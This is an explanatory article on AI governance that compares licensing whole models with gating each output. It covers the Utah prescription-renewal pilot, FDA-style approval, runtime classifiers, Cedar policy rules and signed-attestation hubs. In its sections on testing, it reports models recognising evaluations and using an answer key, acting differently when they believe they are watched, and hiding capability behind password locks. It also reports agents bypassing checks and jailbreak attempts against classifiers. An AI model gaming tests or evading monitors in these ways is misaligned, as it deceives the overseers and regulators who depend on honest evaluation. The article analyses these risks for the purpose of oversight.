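# Checking each AI output or licensing the whole model: two ways to govern AI

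## What is the difference between approving a model and approving an output?

Model licensing and output gating are two ways of keeping artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. Model licensing requires a developer to get approval from a regulator, or a body the regulator recognises, before releasing a model. Output gating checks each answer or action while the system is running and lets it take effect only if it passes. Both practices are much older than AI. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's design before airlines may fly it, and banks screen payments one by one.

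Suppose a patient with high blood pressure asks an AI agent to renew a prescription for another 90 days. The agent asks about side effects, checks for interactions with the patient's other drugs and decides whether to renew. A licensing regulator would test the agent once and, if the results were good enough, let it practise, much as a medical board licenses a doctor and then does not read the doctor's prescriptions. A regulator that relied on gating would require every renewal to pass a check before it reached the pharmacy, and might never approve the agent itself.

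The US state of Utah is running a pilot with an agent from the company Doctronic that begins with approval of each output and, if all goes well, ends with something close to a licence. In the first phase, a physician approves each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the review comes soon after the prescription has gone out, and in the third it covers only a random sample, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

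### Terms

A model is the trained program, a very large set of numbers (parameters, or weights) that turns an input into an output. An output is anything the model produces that can have an effect, such as a paragraph for a reader or an instruction to a pharmacy's computer. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions itself. It usually consists of a model and software that connects the model to other systems.

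A licence is permission that a regulator grants in advance and can refuse. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use "approval regulation" for a demanding form of licensing, in which a company must demonstrate safety through extensive testing and analysis before it may market its product.

The gate is whatever does the checking at runtime. It can be a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs or outputs into allowed and blocked), a set of rules, a verifier of evidence or proofs, or a person, like the physician in Utah. Besides allowing or blocking an action, the gate in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) can request more evidence, hold the action until someone approves it, or only record the action when it cannot stop it.

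A gate can block a harmless output, which is a false alarm, or let through a harmful one, which is a miss. Suppose 1,000 renewal requests come in and 20 of them would hurt the patient. If the gate blocks 49 of the 980 harmless ones, its false alarm rate is 5 per cent. If it lets through 4 of the 20 harmful ones, its miss rate is 20 per cent. A licensing regulator can similarly refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one, but that mistake affects everything the model does.

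### Four questions that separate the regimes

The regimes differ in what the approval covers, when it comes, who gives it and on what evidence.

A licence covers every output the model will ever produce, including kinds that nobody thought to test, whereas approving an output or action covers only that one. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes that an agent may plan and reason freely but cannot carry out a designated high-risk action without approval. The organisation that deploys the agent would decide which actions to designate, and all others would go ahead without the check.

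A licence comes before a model's release, and licensing can start long before then. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, into hardware, training and deployment. Each stage could need its own licence. For example, Microsoft would need one for a data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

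A gate checks a proposed action before it is carried out. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls this the prospective mode, in contrast to a retrospective mode, where the check follows the action. The retrospective mode is a fallback for systems where nothing can intercept the action in time. It is monitoring rather than gating, since the patient may already have the tablets by the time a reviewer discovers a bad prescription renewal.

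A regulator, or a body it recognises, grants a licence, but the gate that checks each output may belong to the developer, the hospital, the pharmacy or a cloud company, some of which earn money when outputs go through. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes splitting the check among several parties, and gives the example of an agent that prescribes a controlled drug. The agent first declares what it wants to do and receives a random identifier for that request. It must then collect attestations, which are signed statements of fact, from three independent sources: the patient-record system, a drug-interaction service and a source that confirms the prescriber's registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Each attestation carries the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse one from another patient or from last week. A central hub verifies the signatures and applies a fixed rule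 that requires no drug interaction, a valid registration that covers this class of drug, and a patient aged at least 18. If anything is missing, the hub refuses the request. The agent delivers the attestations to the hub but cannot forge them, because it does not hold the signing keys.

The two regimes differ most in the evidence they rely on. A regulator licensing a model has to predict how it will act in situations nobody has tried, using test results and the findings of red teams, people who deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Smith, who favours licensing, still described the science of AI evaluation as "very much in its infancy", with even leading developers discovering new capabilities after release. The American College of Physicians (ACP) raised a similar doubt about Utah's plan to drop prior sign-off, arguing that a high rate of agreement between the AI and the reviewing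 physicians does not by itself establish that the tool is safe without them.

A gate checks facts about the case at hand, which is narrower and often easier than judging a whole model. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that gates have weaknesses. A valid signature proves that a fact came from the record system, but the record may still be wrong. Checking preconditions also doesn't reveal why the agent is requesting the drug.

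### Regimes between the two

Licensing and gating are two ends of a range, and one can also be part of the other. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, one of the three facts the gate checks is whether the prescriber's licence is valid, so the gate depends on an earlier approval of the prescriber.

A regulator can approve a model for specific uses only. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets the Doctronic system renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It excludes new prescriptions, controlled or addictive substances, and changes to a treatment plan. This leaves far less to test than a general licence would, but somebody has to make sure the system stays within its approved uses.

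Another option is to approve the users, which is known as vetted or trusted access. Checks still apply at every level of access, but their strictness depends on who the user is. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the AI developer blocks most cybersecurity work on its general models, because the same skills are used to find a flaw and to exploit it, and loosens the blocking for professionals it has vetted. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the default model refused to write a working attack on a published software flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote the attack but refused to try it on a live target. Only the most permissive model, which requires stronger verification, did so.

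The companies do most of this vetting, which is why Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described them as a new centre of power in the security business. Governments also take part. The US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 model from the public, then in June 2026 allowed the company to supply it to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

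The remaining option is to regulate the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should single out large developers rather than particular models or uses. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Their main reason is that rules tied to models go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that failed in September 2024, applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Rules about models also have to define when a model counts as new, which is difficult because developers constantly retrain, combine and extend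 existing models. Some dangers, such as a rival state stealing a secret training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, don't come from any model.

Entity-based regulation determines whom the rules cover, but not what they require. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention options ranging from simple disclosure to the operating licences and continuous inspection that nuclear plants face. It therefore fits the range a little awkwardly. A company is a larger thing to regulate than a model, but supervision of a company continues after release, as gating does.

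Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer might split itself into subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold. They think this would be obvious in an industry with so few firms, and courts have long experience of such tricks. The second is that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers well below the threshold, and they admit they have no very good answer to this.

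### Who runs the model

A checkpoint works only where someone can enforce it, and that depends on whose computers the model runs on.

| Where the model runs | Can model licensing reach it? | Can output gating reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Yes, before release; a regulator with the power to withdraw approval can also act later | Yes, for everything that passes through the servers |
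| Customer's system | Yes for the model, but not for the tools and permissions the customer adds | Partly; it needs the customer's or the host's cooperation |
| Open weights | Only before release | Only if the user installs a gate, or if the recipient of the output has one |
| In-house use | Only if the licence starts at training | Yes, but the developer checks itself unless the law brings in an outsider |

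When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can use a classifier to check every request and answer. The developer can also switch the model off, as Anthropic did for the public after the order of June 2026.

The developer has less control once the model works inside a customer's system. An agent at a hospital uses the hospital's credentials and records, so a check at the developer's end may receive a well-formed instruction to renew a drug but have no information about whether the patient is allergic to it. The hospital has to supply that part of the check. The developer's own monitoring also depends on the host. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires vetted users to let the company retain data so that it can watch for misuse. Customers who reach the models through Google's agent platform have to switch on data sharing first, and those on Amazon Bedrock have to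 wait for a separate set of safeguards. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* also warns that an agent that can write and run code could bypass the developer's check by calling another system directly.

A regulator has only one chance to approve an open-weight model, before its parameters are published. After that, anyone can download and run the model, modify it, and remove any output checks that came with it. Recipients can still check outputs themselves. For example, a pharmacy can demand proof that a prescription is valid, whatever model wrote it. But text that goes straight to a reader, such as instructions for a weapon, doesn't pass through a check like this.

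A licence that applies only at release does not cover in-house use, where a developer runs a model inside the company before or without releasing it. Smith gives theft as one reason to start licensing earlier, since a foreign state can steal a model from a badly secured data centre while the model is still in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that quietly uses a powerful model to trade on the financial markets. The risk comes partly from the model and partly from the staff, strategies and other systems around it, and they see this as a reason for rules that cover the whole company.

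### The case for each

The argument for licensing is that it checks a model before it can do harm. Mark and Scher observe that governments usually regulate after a disaster, as when the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that people may not be able to recover from a disaster caused by an AI system more capable than they are, so the check has to come first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares approval of a large training run with the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Licensing also puts the burden on the developer, who is best placed to find problems in the model. If training has left a model with a tendency to deceive, a clinic that buys it generally won't be able to tell, but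 the developer at least has a chance. Finally, only a decision made before release can keep open weights out of circulation.

Supporters of gating argue that safety depends on circumstances that tests before release can't fully cover. "There is no such thing as a safe model per se," Ball and Ramakrishnan write, because a widely used system constantly faces new attacks. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) adds that even a perfectly aligned agent, one that reliably does what its makers intend, needs limits on what it may do, because alignment is a property of the model, while authority depends on where it is deployed. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to how societies treat physicians, judges and financial officers, who must provide evidence when they act but whose reasoning is left alone. On this view, advance approval can't prevent some errors. For example, an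 agent that passed every test last year can still renew a drug that interacts badly with one another doctor prescribed this morning, unless something makes it check the patient's record.

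## How does approval of a whole model work?

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full procedure for licensing frontier models in the United States, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft designs. Under this procedure, a new federal agency would follow each model from the first plans through to public use.

### From application to withdrawal

A developer first reports how much computing power it plans to use in training, and only a model that will take more than 10^26 operations needs approval. No existing model had used that much when the plan came out in August 2024. The agency could still review a model slightly below the threshold if its design was unusual. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, but unlike a model's capabilities, a developer can state it and an inspector can check it before the model exists.

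Next, the developer applies for permission to train. The application describes the model's design and training data, the training schedule, the safety measures, and the data centres' protections against theft. The developer also predicts how the model will score on standard tests at several points during training. A board of independent experts and agency officials examines these predictions closely, because they determine how much protection the training needs. A developer that overestimates the scores pays for unnecessary safeguards, while one that underestimates them risks a halt to training.

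During training, the agency compares the actual scores with the predicted ones. If a model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and still seemed likely to improve a lot, the board could order a pause.

Meanwhile, the agency and the developer write the two documents on which the decision will rest. The agency leads on a list of requirements, and the developer leads on a plan for the tests that would show the model meets them. The requirements for an aircraft are extremely specific. For example, emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. *Certified Safe* proposes the same precision for AI, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias. It does not offer a full list, and describes writing one as among the hardest problems such a regime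 would face.

After training, the developer runs the tests and argues, requirement by requirement, that the model has passed. The testers must try to bring out the model's worst behaviour, using whatever methods its future users would have. The agency gets full access to the model, including its weights, and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the developer which ones. If the model falls short on a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and redo many of the tests, or ask for a narrower approval that makes the requirement unnecessary.

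Approval comes with conditions. A "model deployment card" lists the permitted ways of offering the model, and any other way is illegal. The card can also require outside monitoring, security at the data centres or an emergency shutdown procedure. The approval does not need regular renewal, but the agency and the developer periodically retest the model with the newest tools and techniques, because these can make an old model more capable. The developer reports harmful incidents and near misses, and inspectors visit. If the developer wants to fix a problem by training the model further, it notifies the agency, and the model normally stays in use during any retesting. The agency can punish breaches by fining the developer or by suspending or revoking the approval.

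Revoking an approval is harder than refusing one. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found that the agency's power peaks just before a product reaches the market and drops significantly afterwards. The same would probably be true of AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that fixing a model after release disrupts the work of people who rely on it.

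### Why the regulator needs both tests and a veto

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Testing and vetoes can also exist separately. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report certain test results to the government but did not make release depend on them, and many licences restrict entry without requiring any testing.

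Testing and the regulator's veto work better together because the veto gives firms a reason to test. Without it, a firm would stop testing once it was satisfied with its product. The regulator usually wants more proof, so the firm runs more tests, in the way the regulator asks.

The veto also influences firms that already have products on sale. Drug companies make more money from new drugs than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a rich company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next drug. Frontier developers would be in a similar position, since they replace their models every year or two, according to *Certified Safe*. Fines are a weaker incentive, and the AI Now Institute complains that large technology companies budget for them.

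### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that helped approval regulation to work for drugs. Frontier AI meets some of them much better than others.

The regulator has to be able to identify the product. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a model can change after approval through fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or scaffolding (software around the model that gives it tools or lets it make several attempts). Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that such changes blur the line between an old model and a new one. The changes also make it hard to pool evidence, because an accident with one version may reveal little about another. This problem has grown since 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use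 more computing power each time it answers. That computing power does not count towards a threshold set for training.

The firms that train leading models are easier to identify because few companies can afford the training. It costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. Far more businesses build products on these models, and they may make changes that affect safety without the expertise or inside information about the model needed to test them properly.

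The hardest condition to meet is that tests can measure the risk. Drug regulators know from experience that some drugs damage the liver, and they can detect the damage and estimate its probability from large trials. Nobody has comparable data on an AI system that helps to start an epidemic or escapes its developer's control. Sometimes people can list what might go wrong but cannot estimate how likely it is, and sometimes they cannot even make the list. Red teams look for the dangers they can imagine, so they do little about the others. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with how stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis never assumed a large enough fall in house prices.

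As of 2026, computer scientists still cannot give robust numerical assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, according to Bengio and colleagues. The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style review suits finished applications better than the general models they are built on, because it may be impossible to list in advance all the harm a general model could do.

A regulator must also be able to see that firms really do the tests. Drug trials are hard to hide because companies have to register the drugs they study, and hospitals and outside scientists take part. An AI developer, however, can test a model on its own computers with nobody watching. *Certified Safe* recalls how Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. A developer could cheat in a similar way with a "password-locked" model, which imitates a weaker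 model until someone enters the password. Secret repeat tests would help, and so would legal protection for whistleblowers, since a Volkswagen employee finally told regulators the truth. AI does not yet meet this condition, but it is probably the easiest of the unmet conditions to create by law, because the government can make access a requirement of approval.

The fifth condition is that firms cannot develop products in secret. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, and its owner can often tell what is happening there. But small models keep catching up, as o1-mini did. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Lowering the threshold to catch such models would cover more and more developers.

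Approval works best when an industry has few firms and other institutions back up the regulator. Frontier AI has few firms, but it has few equivalents of the doctors who refuse to prescribe a doubtful drug or the insurers who refuse to pay for it. Its developers also answer to different governments. Of the notable models developed in 2024, 64.5 per cent came from the US and 24.2 per cent from China, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Countries with lax rules might attract developers, although Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe moved towards the stricter American standards for drugs.

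They conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but they do not rule out creating them. US drug approval took most of a century to develop, and the 1906 law that started it let the government act only after a drug was on the market. But like Mark and Scher, they worry that the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from, which is a reason to develop AI approval faster.

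### How well do tests before release predict what happens later?

Approval assumes that a model will behave after release roughly as it did in the tests. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between a model's behavior in tests and after release an "evaluation gap", and report that reliable testing before release became harder during 2025. In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Mark and Scher describe research from 2025 in which training models to write insecure computer code sometimes made them malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects.

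The format of a test also affects its result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and warns that testing a model on its own gives a false picture if the model will work as an agent. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute found that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, differed by 24 points on its scale depending on whether the user's prompt was phrased as a question.

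A regulator can deal with some of this by testing in more formats and with more tools. A model that recognises the test is harder to deal with. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out from the style of some unusually specific questions that it was probably taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had then found and used the answer key. Anthropic has also found signs of recognition in models' internal activity on about 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. Models often show these signs without mentioning that they might be in a test. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned this in only about 9 per cent of transcripts.

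A model's ability to recognise tests matters mainly if it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, investigated this by altering a model's reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they suppressed thoughts about being in a test, and less often when they added such thoughts. Training against covert behaviour reduced it but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the reduction may have come from the models getting better at spotting tests.

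Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference in behaviour the evaluation differential:

ED = P_T − P_D

Here P_T is how often the model behaves a certain way in test-like conditions, and P_D is how often it does so in ordinary use. Suppose a regulator will accept scheming, where a model secretly works against its instructions, in at most 10 per cent of cases. A model with a P_T of 5 per cent passes. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, ED is −20 and P_D is 5 − (−20) = 25 per cent, two and a half times the limit.

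More tests of the same kind will not reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. An average over equal numbers of tests and realistic cases will not reveal it either, because a model that misbehaves in every realistic case and in no test has the same average misbehaviour rate, 50 per cent, as one that misbehaves half the time in both. The regulator has to measure the two conditions separately, which requires building cases that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

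It is unclear how large the effect usually is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues (2026) that adding or removing remarks about being in a test has at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) in which the effect varied in size and direction between models. So regulators have no standard correction they could apply to every model's score.

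Tests can still provide good evidence that a model is dangerous. If a model writes a working cyberattack in the laboratory, it is able to write one, whether or not it recognised the test. A clean result is weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently, or the testers may have missed something. Tests before release therefore give a regulator better grounds for refusing a licence than for granting one.

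In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A licensing law has to specify whether a model can be approved when test results are as inconclusive as these. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer would have to show that the model is safe, so inconclusive results would not be enough.

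### In-house use and open weights

A release licence does not cover in-house use. This gap matters because, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. Carpenter and Ezell write that someone may steal an unreleased model, whereas an unapproved drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will seize and use it.

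Like Smith's proposal, *Certified Safe* starts earlier, by requiring permission before training. It also counts use by the company's own staff as deployment that needs approval, though perhaps with fewer requirements on matters like social bias. Before training, however, the regulator has less to test. It can inspect the plans and the security of the building, but it has only forecasts of what the model will be able to do, and the forecasting methods can miss abilities that appear suddenly.

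Approval before the first in-house use avoids that problem, because by then the model exists, but it is easier to evade. A large training run is hard to hide, but once it is over a developer can quietly copy the model and let its engineers use it. *Certified Safe* counts this among the hardest enforcement problems and relies on whistleblowers to expose such use. A regulator that wants protection against theft and evidence of how the model behaves would need to require approval at both points.

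Revoking the licence of an open-weights model does not recall the copies that people have downloaded. If later retesting shows that new tools have made the model dangerous, the developer cannot repair those copies.

Tests before release therefore have to cover what other people might do to the model. *Certified Safe* suggests that testers should consider fine-tuning an open model to bring out its worst behaviour, since any user could do the same. Testers cannot try tools that don't exist yet, so a cautious regulator would demand a larger margin of safety than for a model on the developer's own servers. Some models would then get a licence as an online service but not as a download, which would hurt research because open models let outsiders study highly capable systems.

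### The free-speech objection

In the United States, developers could challenge a licensing law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher think that requiring a licence to release a model would be an "administrative" prior restraint, if the First Amendment covers models. Courts accept such licensing schemes more readily than outright bans on publication, which the government can justify only by showing that publication will cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

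Whether the First Amendment covers models is uncertain. In the 1990s an academic named Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence for his encryption program, and a federal court agreed that the program was speech because researchers used such code to communicate ideas. Mark and Scher think this reasoning protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but probably not the weights, which are numbers that nobody uses to communicate anything. The case for protecting a model's outputs is stronger. A person who writes with a model is still speaking, and the First Amendment also protects the people who want to read the result. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that the protection is strong, because the Supreme Court had not ruled on either question when they wrote in 2025.

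A statute could partly meet the objection through its procedures. Courts expect a licensing scheme for speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge. They also expect the government to bear the burden of justifying a refusal, which is hard to reconcile with *Certified Safe*, where the developer has to prove safety. Clear standards may also be hard to provide at first, since *Certified Safe* suggests starting with broader principles while the agency is inexperienced. As a compromise, the statute could make the developer supply the evidence but make the agency name the requirement the model failed and defend that finding in court.

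The statute could also focus on what models do rather than what they say. Courts are more lenient towards rules that ignore the content of speech, and may not require the same procedural safeguards for them. A test of whether a model seeks power or deceives its operators might count as such a rule. A test of whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon singles out a subject, so the government would probably have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

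Mark and Scher believe that requiring approval of a whole model could survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on support for terrorist groups that covered even training in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not require the government to prove that an attack was imminent. Critics can answer that a language model's conduct consists almost entirely of text, and that training a model to pass safety tests may alter what it says about other subjects, including politics.

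The AI Now Institute suggests another way to reduce the risk in court: requiring approval for a product's sale rather than its marketing. This would miss any AI model that its developer gives away. Mark and Scher advise defining the dangerous information precisely, perhaps starting from the risk categories that OpenAI and Anthropic already use. But a more precise definition gives the agency less room to refuse a model because of a danger that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law.

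## How does a check on each output work?

The value of passing a gate depends on what the gate checks. A classifier estimates whether an output looks harmful. Fixed rules test whether an action stays within set limits. Some gates confirm the facts behind an action with outside sources, and the most demanding require a mathematical proof that the output meets a written requirement. Stronger checks suit fewer kinds of output. A person, like the physician in Utah, can take over cases that an automatic gate can't resolve.

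### Classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It starts with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic then generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the classifiers on them.

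The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, cut the success rate of attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But it raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests.

The version of January 2026 works in two stages, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe in detail. As Claude processes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces a large set of internal numbers called activations. The first stage is a probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

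p = σ(W·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, W the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd word does not trigger it. It adds very little computation because Claude has already computed the activations. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

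The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to the second stage, a separate language model trained for this task. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second model 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. The probe can be oversensitive because the exchanges it flags go to the second stage instead of being refused immediately. Both stages judge the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. They also work while Claude is still writing, so they can stop an answer partway through.

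In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 per cent of requests. It adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. The older design was reported in 2025 to refuse 0.38 per cent of real traffic, but it refused only 0.073 per cent when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. The two-stage design therefore probably didn't cause most of the fall in refusals, though it clearly lowered the cost.

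Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the new system. In roughly 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers of the rebuilt older system had found 13 in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate, although the new system's rate is very rough because it is based on a single discovery. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Paid testers also found no such attack on an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

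A pass from a classifier means that the output scored below a threshold for the kinds of harm covered in training. The score is an estimate and doesn't measure anything else, so a weapons classifier would pass a prescription for the wrong drug.

### Fixed rules

Actions are easier to check than prose because they have parts that a computer can read. A request to renew a prescription names the patient, the drug and the number of days, and a rule can set limits on each.

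Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, is designed for writing such rules. Each rule permits or forbids an action by a kind of user on a kind of object, and can add conditions. For the Utah pilot, one rule might permit the agent to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and another might forbid it to renew any controlled substance. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. A 60-day renewal of a blood-pressure drug would pass. A 60-day renewal of an opioid would fail because a rule forbids it, and a 45-day renewal of any drug would fail because no rule permits it.

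Unlike a classifier, this kind of gate doesn't estimate anything, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. The rules are also outside the model, so an attacker who misleads the agent can't make the gate ignore them. Software can check the rules before anyone uses them. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a Cedar tool that translates policies into logical formulas. The tool can then determine, across all possible requests, whether one policy permits any request that another refuses, and produce an example if so.

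The program that applies the rules could still contain a mistake. According to *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), Cedar's developers have a mathematically verified model of how the language should behave, but they use random tests to check that the real program matches it. The paper proposes generating the program from the rules, with a proof that the two agree. This requires a simpler language that can express fewer rules.

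A bigger practical problem is strictness. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used AI to turn an 88-rule safety policy for medical-records agents into Cedar. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the 88 rules by hand. The team then ran recordings of agents doing a standard set of medical-records tasks through the new gate. In one group of 50 recordings, the prompts were designed to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy. The agent tried to change a record in 34 of these, and the gate blocked all 34.

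But the gate also blocked actions in ordinary tasks. In one group of 300 recordings, the agent tried to change a record in 89, and the gate blocked all 89. The two rules that blocked actions most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before changing anything. An agent that skips those steps breaks the policy but may not endanger anyone. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the gate enforced, but not whether the agents could still do their jobs. They also warn, based on their own field tests, that developers tend to turn the protection off entirely when the rules are too narrow.

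Rules like these can block an agent's instruction to another system, but they can't stop the agent from giving a patient bad advice in conversation. Cedar also keeps no memory of earlier requests, which matters when harm builds up over many steps. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviews the tests researchers use for agents and finds that most state no requirement precise enough to check. Simple rules can enforce many of the requirements that are precise enough, although some still need a model's judgement.

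A request that passes is within the limits only as the agent described it. Suppose a rule requires a check for drug interactions before each prescription renewal. If the agent itself reports whether the check was done, a false "yes" will pass.

### Independent evidence

The hub that Salfeld-Nebgen proposes for controlled drugs addresses this problem by taking the facts from independent sources rather than from the agent. Each source uses a private key to sign the facts, such as "no interaction found", together with its own name, the request's identifier and an expiry time. If anyone changes any part of the signed data, the signature no longer matches.

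The hub checks each signature against a public key registered in advance. It also confirms that every identifier matches the current request, that no attestation has expired and that none is missing. It then applies a rule, also written in Cedar, using only the facts in the attestations. The rule includes the requirements on interactions, registration and age. If the patient has transferred from another clinic, it also requires the hub to have already approved the release of their earlier records, with a signed receipt from that approval as evidence.

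If the request passes, the hub either issues the prescription itself or gives the agent a permission that works only for this action. The hub records the decision and the evidence in a log. Each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the entries before it, so altering an old entry invalidates the later ones. An auditor can use the log to recheck the signatures, reapply the rule and see whether the hub decided correctly.

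This check is considerably stronger than a fixed rule alone, because a pass means that independent sources recently confirmed every required fact about the particular request. It can still fail if a source's records are wrong or if someone steals a source's private key, which would let them sign whatever they like.

Facts can also change after the check. Suppose the interaction service attests at noon that a drug is safe for the patient, and the attestation expires at 12:05. At 12:02 another doctor prescribes a second drug that interacts with the first. The hub could still approve the first drug at 12:04. A shorter expiry time or a second check just before the action would reduce this risk but not remove it.

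Salfeld-Nebgen lists other limits. The hub enforces the organisation's rule even if the rule is bad, and it can't detect whether an agent is pursuing a harmful goal through a series of individually legitimate actions. Collecting evidence from several services takes time and engineering work, so the method is a poor fit for large numbers of routine actions. The hub is still a proof of concept, and its medical example is an illustration rather than a clinical trial.

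Some requirements are calculations, so the answer can't be looked up in an outside source. For a dose calculation, Salfeld-Nebgen would let the agent run approved code and submit a proof that the code ran correctly.

### Machine-checked proof

A formal proof is an argument written so precisely that a computer can check every step. Finding a proof may be very hard, but the program that checks it can be small and simple. This makes proofs attractive for governing AI, because people can let a system they don't trust search for the proof and rely only on the checker.

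Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, call their version proof-carrying output. A named authority, such as a tax agency, publishes a rule φ that a computer can always decide. The rule takes signed inputs x and the AI's output y, and the output complies if φ(x, y) = 1. The AI must supply a proof that it complies along with the output.

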